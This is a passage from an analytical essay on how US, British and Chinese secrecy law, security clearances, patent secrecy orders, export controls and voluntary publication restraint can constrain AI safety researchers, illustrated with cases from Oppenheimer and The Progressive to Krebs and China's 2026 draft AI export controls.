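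A recent case may give critics of the government more protection. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance through a presidential memorandum in 2025, without the individual review that other people get. In December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the government had barely disputed that it revoked his clearance because he had represented clients who complained about the government. Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali reasoned that a court could examine how officials revoked a clearance without second-guessing their view of the security risk.

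The government appealed. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reported that, in a related case in May 2026, a Justice Department lawyer told the appeals court that judges could not review a president's clearance orders even if the orders targeted all Catholics or all Jews. The court heard Zaid's case the same day and had not ruled by June, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) page.

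Even if Zaid wins, most researchers would struggle to use the precedent. His evidence included a public memorandum that named him. An agency that wanted to punish a critic quietly could instead cite her foreign contacts or leave an alert unresolved. She would then have to prove the agency's motive without seeing most of its files.

### J. Robert Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance, the best-known revocation in American science, began with a dispute about weapons policy. Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and afterwards chaired the committee of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead anyway.

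The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Its letter of charges listed his friendships with communists, his changing accounts of a wartime approach about passing information to the Soviet Union, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954 and found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result four to one. They cited "fundamental defects" in his character and his association with communists, and denied that his views on the bomb had played any part.

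Secrecy made the hearing unfair. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The commission's lawyer could surprise witnesses with documents that the defence had never seen. The FBI also listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the commission's decision. The commissioners could have let it lapse, which would have ended his access to secrets without a public verdict on his character. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

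The charges about the wartime approach were serious, and he admitted lying to security officers about it. But officials had known most of the facts for years and had kept him on, so it is hard to believe that his advice on the hydrogen bomb made no difference, whatever the commissioners wrote.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect election systems from hackers. President Trump dismissed him in November 2020, after he said that year's election was secure and refused to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen it. Krebs later joined the cybersecurity company SentinelOne as its chief intelligence and public policy officer.

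On 9 April 2025 Trump revoked Chris Krebs's security clearance in the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. Trump accused Krebs of using his office to suppress conservative views about the election and COVID-19, and of pressing social media companies to help. Those would be abuses of power if true, but Trump also listed as misconduct that Krebs had "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government in the same memorandum, so Krebs lost his clearance before anyone had investigated.

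The same memorandum suspended the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review. Satter's *Ex-CISA chief Chris Krebs leaving SentinelOne following Trump pressure* (2025) reported that the White House never publicly explained why it targeted the company. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, according to CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum and told colleagues "this is my fight, not the company's", according to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*.

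Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that other security companies mostly kept quiet. Many of them sell to the government and had an obvious reason for caution, but their silence doesn't prove that they were afraid, since companies often avoid commenting on a rival's troubles.

Universities are exposed to the same tactic. On the day of the Krebs order, Trump also suspended the clearances of Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, and of people at institutions associated with him. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) includes the University of Pennsylvania among those institutions.

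SentinelOne could easily manage without a few cleared staff, but a safety nonprofit with a single secret contract might have only three people cleared to work on it. An order against one outspoken employee could stop the project. Her colleagues would then have a reason to want her to keep quiet or leave, even if they agreed with her.

### Inside an AI safety group

Normally, only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. In rare cases, officials give a foreign specialist limited access to particular information, but not to anything classified Top Secret. AI safety groups recruit internationally, so a group that takes on classified work will probably have to leave out some of the people best able to do it.

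In February 2025 about 60 foreign staff, mostly from China, lost access to the campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear laboratory, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). A new law had barred citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from the nuclear laboratories unless they were US residents. Foreign staff at these laboratories do unclassified work, often in basic science. Livermore moved the excluded staff to a building off campus, where one physicist could still run simulations but some colleagues no longer had the equipment to continue their experiments. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the exclusion was a mistake because the laboratories already knew how to manage the risk.

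A clearance also divides the colleagues who remain. In a group of twelve researchers, perhaps seven are citizens and three of those get clearances. The three return from a secret briefing and say the group should stop testing one kind of cyberattack and concentrate on another. They cannot explain why, so the other nine can trust or ignore their advice but cannot argue with it. If the three are also the most senior, the group will probably do as they suggest.

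A safety group with cleared staff might report publicly that it has raised its estimate of a model's danger for reasons it cannot disclose. Readers can't check the estimate, and a critic can't show that the evidence is weak. A cleared colleague who thinks it is weak can't explain why in public, so a mistake could survive for years. The government can declassify the parts of the evidence that support its position and keep the rest secret.

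Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, described a subtler effect in his memoir *Secrets* (2002). In late 1968 he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become the president's national security adviser, how access to the most restricted intelligence would affect him. Ellsberg said Kissinger would be excited at first, then feel foolish for having written about these subjects for years without it. Within weeks, he would start to think everyone who lacked the access was a fool. Whenever an outside expert gave him advice, he would wonder what the expert would say after reading the secret reports, so he would stop learning from such people. He would also have to hide what he knew from them, and would come to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe. Ellsberg thought it took two or three years to learn how limited and misleading the secret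 material could be.

This is only testimony, and Ellsberg published it more than thirty years after the conversation. He is also partly a counterexample, since he had this access and still turned against the war. But the account is plausible, and it suggests how an expert might become less free to reach a finding even if nobody instructs her. For example, a cleared evaluator might dismiss an uncleared colleague's objection to the statistics in a secret test, although the colleague would need no secrets to be right about them.

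### Britain and China

British vetting resembles the American system. An employer must sponsor the applicant, and the checks become more intrusive as the secrets become more sensitive. The Security Check, the usual requirement for regular access to Secret material, covers criminal records, security service records and finances. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, adds a long interview with the applicant and inquiries among people who know them. Foreign citizens can sometimes pass the Security Check if they have lived in Britain long enough, which makes it easier for an international research group to stay together. Staff and contractors who lose their clearance can appeal to an independent panel, but the panel can only make recommendations.

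Britain relies more on criminal law than on contracts to keep former insiders quiet. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, people who work or have worked for the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about that work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. A minister can extend the same rule to an outside expert by notifying the expert in writing. For other officials and government contractors, the act covers only certain subjects, such as defence and international relations, and prosecutors must generally show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2002 that a defendant charged under the intelligence-service rule could not argue that the disclosure had served the public interest.

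A researcher who did contract work for UK AISI could fall under the rules for contractors. One who only held a grant probably would not, though the grant agreement would still require her to keep the department's confidential information secret. "Signing the Official Secrets Act" only reminds people of duties they already have. American and British law can also bind some people who have never held a clearance.

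China openly controls the movements of people who hold state secrets. They need permission to travel abroad while they are in the job and for a period afterwards. Officials there have reportedly extended similar limits to people in private AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The following month, The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been unable to travel freely abroad because the company held their passports.

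These reports relied largely on unnamed sources and mostly concerned company staff, so it is unclear how far the limits apply to independent safety researchers. But Chinese and foreign researchers exchange ideas about AI risk at conferences and private meetings, and a researcher who needs permission to attend has a reason not to offend the officials who grant it.

American officials have discouraged travel more gently. Peter Littlewood, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told Physics Today that the Energy Department never forbade him to visit China, but officials kept adding questions for him to answer and made it clear that staying home would save the lawyers a lot of time. Another scientist in the United States has stopped answering emails from China to avoid being flagged as a risk. Littlewood and other scientists could still criticise the policy in a magazine, although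 several spoke only on condition of anonymity.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

Some dangers can be tested well only by people with security clearances. A physicist who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer would work. Governments keep many of the correct answers secret, so a physicist who has only textbooks might be alarmed by a confident but useless reply, or overlook a short one that solved a real problem. Much more of the relevant biology is public, but the secret records of old weapons programmes include unpublished failures that help a tester judge which steps are difficult. In cybersecurity, intelligence agencies know of weaknesses in real systems that the systems' owners have not found. A test based only on published weaknesses may mostly measure how well a model remembers its training data.

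Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, suggests that only a few people need access to classified information. In 2025 the agency's experts gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, written so that staff without clearances could use it. Anthropic then built a filter that sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests. Its engineers could measure the filter's mistakes without learning how to build a bomb, but they had to trust the agency that the list was correct.

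Most AI safety research does not require a security clearance. With access to a model and enough computing power, researchers can study whether it deceives its users or whether its safety training survives modification. Groups that work on these questions lose little by declining a clearance, but it is very difficult to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons without one.

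## Secrecy imposed by law on work done outside government

A researcher who has never held a clearance or signed a secrecy agreement can still break American secrecy law. Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a private group's paper. But Congress has passed stricter laws on nuclear weapons, some patent applications and technical knowledge shared with foreigners.

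These laws coerce people rather than capture them, but they matter to capture because an agency that could use one has leverage when it proposes a gentler arrangement. A researcher who signs the wrong contract can also lose a legal exemption that would have protected her.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. The current definition, from the 1954 version of the act, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material in them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have removed the data from the category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. On the usual reading, a student who works out part of a bomb design at home creates a secret as soon as she writes it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

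The rule applies even if no official has acted, and the student may not find out until someone at the Energy Department reads her notes. She commits a crime if she shares them with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if she intended the harm. The government can also ask a court to stop her from publishing. The act provides no appeal board, so she can only ask the department to declassify the information, or make her case in court once the government sues or charges her.

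Officials have rarely used the rule against private work. They let researchers openly study new ways of enriching uranium until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately.

The one serious court test began in February 1979, when a freelance writer, Howard Morland, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Progressive, the Wisconsin magazine publishing the article, asked the Energy Department to check its technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

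In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication of a magazine article on 9 March and granted a longer injunction on 26 March. The government argued that it could censor even public facts if someone combined them in a dangerous way. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the material was public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner.

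Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but that wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He ruled for the government because of this "disparity of risk".

By that reasoning, the government would win almost any case in which the judge accepted that publication carried some chance of catastrophe, and AI safety researchers often write about catastrophes. Warren stressed that he was applying a specific statute, which the government had lacked when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. But he also concluded that the expected harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute. A government lawyer who wanted to block a paper on AI and biological weapons could quote that conclusion, although a preliminary ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other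 courts.

Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers got security clearances to read it, but Morland and the editors refused clearances because the required promise of secrecy could have stopped them from publishing. The lawyers therefore couldn't discuss parts of the government's case with their clients.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, if research revealed a means of destruction and also raised questions the public needed to discuss. Warren offered a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a chair to mediate over the deletions, but the magazine declined.

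In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out a similar design, and the government dropped the case the next day, before a higher court could rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October, and The Progressive ran the article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free speech.

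The government had kept the article out of print for six months, and the constitutional question remains open. One weakness in the government's case was the wording of the act, which forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data. A column in the New York Law Journal argued that national security statutes usually distinguish communicating from publishing, and that the government had already lost this argument in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren had no doubt that "communicate" covered publication in a magazine.

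### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to people who seek a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publicly explaining how the invention works. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and refer matches to agencies such as the Navy or the NSA. According to an April 2026 Federal Register notice, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an agency thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The commissioner cannot weigh the agency's opinion against the inventor's interests.

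Inventors can't look up which subjects are on the list. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the last readable version released dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. Britain has a similar system but released its 2008 list with few redactions.

While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor gets no patent and may not tell anyone about the invention without permission. If she tells anyone without permission, she can lose her right to the patent and face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. She can petition the Patent Office to lift it and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing why an agency objected.

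She can also claim compensation, but it is hard to win. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) points out that an inventor who has never been able to sell the product has little evidence of its value. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

Challenging an order on free speech grounds is harder still. Inventors who had designed a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force over the secrecy order on their invention, but the government had already lifted it. In 2015 a federal court held that they could no longer challenge the order because it had ended. If they had sued earlier, the government could have argued that the case would reveal state secrets. Nestor searched two legal databases and found only one other relevant free speech claim, from a man who could never show that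 an order existed.

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which collects Patent Office figures. Hansen gave a newer total of 6,543 in February 2026. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before, and almost half came from the Navy. The government seldom lifts an order. It rescinded 81 over the five years to September 2024, or fewer than three a year for every thousand in force.

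Most of these inventions come from the government or its contractors. The rest belong to private inventors, whose orders officials label "John Doe". FAS counted 76 new John Doe orders in those five years and none in 2024, while Hansen reported 18 for 2025. The NSA requested only two of the 674 new orders over the same five years, so cryptographers and AI researchers probably face little risk of an NSA-requested order at present.

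### George Davida and Carl Nicolai

The NSA showed less restraint in 1978. That spring George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order forbidding him to discuss an encryption device for which he had applied for a patent. He and a colleague had designed it with money from the National Science Foundation. Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in the Pacific Northwest received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. They had developed it in their spare time and hoped to sell it to the public.

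Davida's university protested publicly, and the press covered both cases. The NSA had Davida's order lifted within about two months and Nicolai's later that year. Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error because similar material was already in print. Davida got his patent in 1980.

The two cases were probably easier to win than most. Davida's university supported him, and both inventors were willing to talk to journalists even though they risked prison for violating a secrecy order. An inventor who quietly obeyed would have had no such help, and the NSA would have had little reason to reconsider the order. Embarrassment over the cases also helped push the NSA towards voluntary review of cryptography papers.

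### What secrecy orders cost

The economist Daniel Gross measured the effects of an earlier programme in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so Gross could see which inventions had been secret and track what inventors did next.

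The orders succeeded in keeping the technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder for firms to turn the inventions into products. Firms whose inventions came under orders moved their later patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted some fifteen years, until at least 1960. Myers found that funders had to pay scientists a substantial amount to change topics, whereas these firms changed fields without being paid to.

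*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gianluca Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri, compares patents that had been subject to a secrecy order under the 1951 act with similar patents that had not. Far fewer later patents cited the formerly secret ones or resembled them in wording. The gap remained after the orders ended and inventors could read about the technology.

Neither study can weigh these losses against whatever harm secrecy prevented. Both also rely on patents, and a company can often profit from an invention it cannot discuss. An academic's career depends on publishing, so an academic might abandon a restricted topic even sooner than a company would.

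Few AI safety researchers apply for patents, and those who publish a method without applying for one avoid the Invention Secrecy Act. American inventors can also publish first and apply up to a year later. Nestor argues that a secrecy order has much less left to protect by then. An AI company that wanted to patent a way of monitoring its models would be more exposed to an order.

### Export controls and the Meyer letter

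Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. A researcher exports such knowledge if she emails it abroad, and usually if she explains it to a foreign colleague in her own lab, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. If the subject is on a control list, she may need a licence first. A deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress has shielded most licensing decisions from ordinary court review, so a refused applicant mainly has to appeal to the department that refused her.

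In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that authors who published work on cryptography without a licence might be breaking the arms export rules, which treated encryption as a weapon. A Cornell University conference that autumn was due to include such papers. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the IEEE, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

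Two students of Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had helped invent public-key cryptography, were due to speak at Cornell. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman more easily than the students, so he presented their papers while they stood beside him on the stage. Nobody was prosecuted, but one letter from a man with no authority to send it had led Stanford to plan for a criminal case.

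In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel privately advised the White House that requiring private scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The State Department nevertheless kept encryption on its list, and scientists who didn't know about the advice had to assume that the licensing rules applied as written.

### *Bernstein v. United States*

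Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The department said he did. Bernstein sued in 1995, and officials then conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but not the program.

A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The government moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, kept much the same restrictions, and lost again. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline for a final decision, and no need to defend a refusal in court.

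The former officials in *Edgar v. Haines* made similar complaints about pre-publication review and lost. Unlike Bernstein, they had signed agreements with their agencies. American judges have generally been much less willing to let the government censor people who never agreed to it.

Bernstein's victory set a weaker precedent than it first seemed to. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open how strictly the government could regulate code. In both Bernstein's case and The Progressive's, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the limits of its authority,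 which left it some power to threaten other researchers.

### The exemption for fundamental research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning military technology from open science. In August 1982, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department raised concerns about export controls. The following month, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

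The Corson panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or scientific publications. It recommended that the government leave most university research unrestricted and classify the few projects that needed secrecy. For a narrow grey area, the panel would have allowed some limits if a technology was moving quickly towards use, had clear military applications, would soon help the Soviet Union, and was not available from less careful countries. Even then, it preferred to let an agency comment on a paper for 60 days but not block it.

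President Reagan adopted the main idea in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If federally funded research of this kind needs protection, the agency is supposed to classify it. The agency may not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for the restriction. That exception preserved the export laws and the Atomic Energy Act. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

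Under the Commerce Department's export rules, research results are exempt from control if the researcher intends to publish them and is free to do so. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets or for patentable ideas without affecting the exemption. But if the researcher accepts a national security veto over publication, results still under the veto aren't exempt. The exemption in the State Department's export rules covers only research at American universities, so an independent nonprofit couldn't rely on it.

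The nonprofit that let a security agency strike any passage from its papers on water-treatment plants might therefore need export licences before its foreign staff could read some of the results. This would depend on the subject, since most technical knowledge needs no licence for most countries. But the director would now have to find out whether the results needed one, probably by hiring a lawyer.

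John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for violating arms export controls in his research. He worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He let graduate students from China and Iran take part and carried project documents on a trip to China. Roth argued that the research was not yet weapons technology, but a jury convicted him in 2008 and he received a four-year sentence. A professor doing openly publishable plasma research with the same students would normally have needed no licence.

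### What could cover AI safety research

Most AI safety research falls outside all of these laws. A researcher can study whether models deceive their users, explain how a model works internally or criticise a government's tests without using nuclear data or controlled technology. If she has signed no agreement and publishes her results, no agency can demand to see them before publication.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are easier to control than papers. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on commercial AI, and that the openness of much AI software complicates them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted weights already published. In May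 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A future administration could issue a similar rule under the same act. Such a rule would mostly not affect researchers who study open models, but it would restrict researchers who wanted to send a company's unpublished weights to colleagues abroad.

Results about dangerous abilities are riskiest when they concern nuclear weapons. A model's correct, unpublished answer about bomb design would seem to fit the definition of Restricted Data, although no court has considered a machine's output. A nonprofit that wrote its own test questions and reference answers on the subject might create Restricted Data without knowing it, which is another reason to leave such tests to people with clearances. *The Progressive* raises a further worry because Morland gathered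 scattered public facts into a useful plan by hand, and evaluators often test whether a model can do the same.

No law makes biological information born secret. Export controls cover some unpublished technology for producing dangerous pathogens, but a researcher is generally free to publish a finding about a model's biological knowledge unless she used classified or otherwise restricted material. The government could still ask a judge for an injunction, as it did against The Progressive, but it would have to prove an immediate and grave danger without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act to support its case.

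In 2013 the United States and about 40 other countries agreed to control exports of intrusion software, which defeats a computer's defences, and of the technology for developing it. When the Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to report a flaw to a foreign software company or discuss it with a foreign colleague. The department withdrew the proposal and negotiated changes with the other countries. Its 2021 rules exempt sharing vulnerabilities with the people who need to fix them. That exemption exists because many outsiders objected early, and it benefits AI researchers who find that a model can write working attacks.

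Under the export rules, a researcher can usually post an attack method on the internet without a licence, because published information is exempt. If she thinks the method is too dangerous to publish and sends it privately to five trusted colleagues in other countries, she may need a licence. AI safety researchers often favour this kind of limited sharing, so the rules are harder on some of the people who are trying to be careful. An agency can offer to solve the problem by handling the information itself, but the researcher would then depend on the agency to decide who sees her work.

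### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, including 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the bans would cover core technology for models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the bans would also cover AI-driven generation of malicious code, according to Jinrongjie's *Commerce Ministry Responds on Plan to Add AI to Export Catalogue* (2026).

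The controls would cover large models that met thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations of training computation, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule, or at least 2 trillion parameters. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explained that foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also cited a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories were asking whether the rules covered training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad.

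The draft exempts technology already made public through academic papers or open-source releases. Foreign safety researchers could therefore keep studying Chinese models with public weights, which many rely on because American companies keep their best models closed. The Chinese exemption looks narrower than the American one because it covers only technology that is already public, while the Commerce Department's rules also protect results that a researcher still intends to publish. A Chinese researcher who wanted a foreign colleague to check a new finding about malicious code before publication might not be exempt.

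The effect on new open releases is less clear. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed registration for open release of their models. The ministry's list of exports that need registration does not mention academic papers or joint research, but the ministry can add to it by notice. Chinese safety researchers who work with foreigners therefore have a reason to ask officials before sharing anything new, even if the final rules turn out not to require it.

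## Requests to hold back research voluntarily

Officials can often prevent a result from being published by asking the researcher to withhold it. A request does not require a statute, so it can cover research that secrecy laws do not, including most work on AI safety. It can also take effect within hours and leave no document for a judge to review.

### How officials ask

Requests to hold back research usually start with an official privately warning a researcher, her employer or a journal editor that publishing a result would do serious harm. Often the official can't explain why because the reasons are secret, so the researcher must either trust the official or risk a harm she can't assess. She may not know who else has received the warning, which makes it hard to ask colleagues whether the warning is reasonable.

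An official who asks a researcher to hold back her work may also appeal to her sense of duty. AI safety researchers are probably more receptive to this than most scientists, because many of them chose the field out of fear of a disaster and already keep some dangerous results to themselves. They will tend to agree even when the official is exaggerating the danger.

An agency that expects to make many requests may propose a regular review, in which researchers send it their papers before publication and it suggests changes. Researchers can still ignore the advice, but the agency learns what the whole field is working on, and anyone who skips the review begins to look irresponsible.

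Researchers also know that refusing might lead to a law. Officials seldom need to point this out, but Bobby Inman, a former NSA director who was then deputy director of the CIA, did so in January 1982. He told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists should agree to voluntary review because Congress was likely to impose something stricter if they didn't. He had first proposed review for cryptography, and now suggested it for parts of computing, lasers, manufacturing and crop forecasts as well.

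American courts allow officials to persuade people to stay silent, but not to threaten them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors "advice" about objectionable books and mentioned possible prosecution. The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). However, a researcher who gave in to a threat is the person best placed to sue, and she may want to stay on good terms with the agency. Outsiders have little chance of success. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the court turned away social media users who complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, because they had not shown that the officials caused the removals. A researcher who never got to read a withheld paper would have the same difficulty showing that officials caused it to be withheld.

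A researcher who doesn't depend on an agency can refuse its request to hold back research without losing much. If her clearance, grant or access to models depends on the agency, she may be unable to refuse, and the request then becomes a means of capture.

### When silence holds

A request to hold back research can fail if even one group publishes. Suppose each group that could make a discovery has a 90% chance of keeping quiet for a year, and each decides independently. The probability that *n* groups all keep quiet is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three groups and 12% for twenty.

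Real groups also watch each other. A group that expects a rival to publish has a reason to publish first, because by staying silent it would lose the credit without preventing any harm. Restraint is therefore most likely to last when only a few groups could make the discovery, they all believe it is dangerous, and none expects a rival to publish soon. Nuclear physicists failed to withhold their results in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, after these conditions had changed.

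### Nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned a British patent on the idea to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939, when Szilard was living in New York, American physicists learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. Szilard saw that if each splitting nucleus also released two or more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and someone might be able to build a bomb.

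On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was likely to look for the neutrons released in uranium fission, and raised the possibility of not publishing such results. The team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. One member had taken the paper to the airport himself so that it would reach London sooner.

Szilard and Enrico Fermi were running similar experiments at Columbia University. They sent their results to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked secrecy and agreed reluctantly. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a wider arrangement. Physicists would still submit papers to establish who had been first, but journals would hold them back.

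Joliot-Curie and his colleagues replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of related work in Washington. They probably also believed in open science and wanted to be first. The Columbia group then let its papers appear in April. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate that each splitting nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a new explosive.

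Szilard had no authority over anyone, and at least three groups were racing towards the same result in peacetime. Many physicists also doubted that a bomb was practical, so he was asking them to give up credit they could count on because of a danger they doubted was real.

By the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied Paris, and two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues had fled to Britain, where research on fission was now secret. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to set up a review committee for American journals. Editors sent the committee papers on sensitive subjects, and Breit passed the ones on uranium to a few specialists, who advised whether to publish. If they advised against it, the author could agree to delay publication, and the journal recorded the date it had received the paper.

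That record removed much of the reason to race to publish. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their first papers on plutonium early in 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them in 1946 with the original submission dates. Henry Smyth, who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project in 1945, described the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. The arrangement also became easier to run because most of the physicists who might have submitted papers soon joined secret war work.

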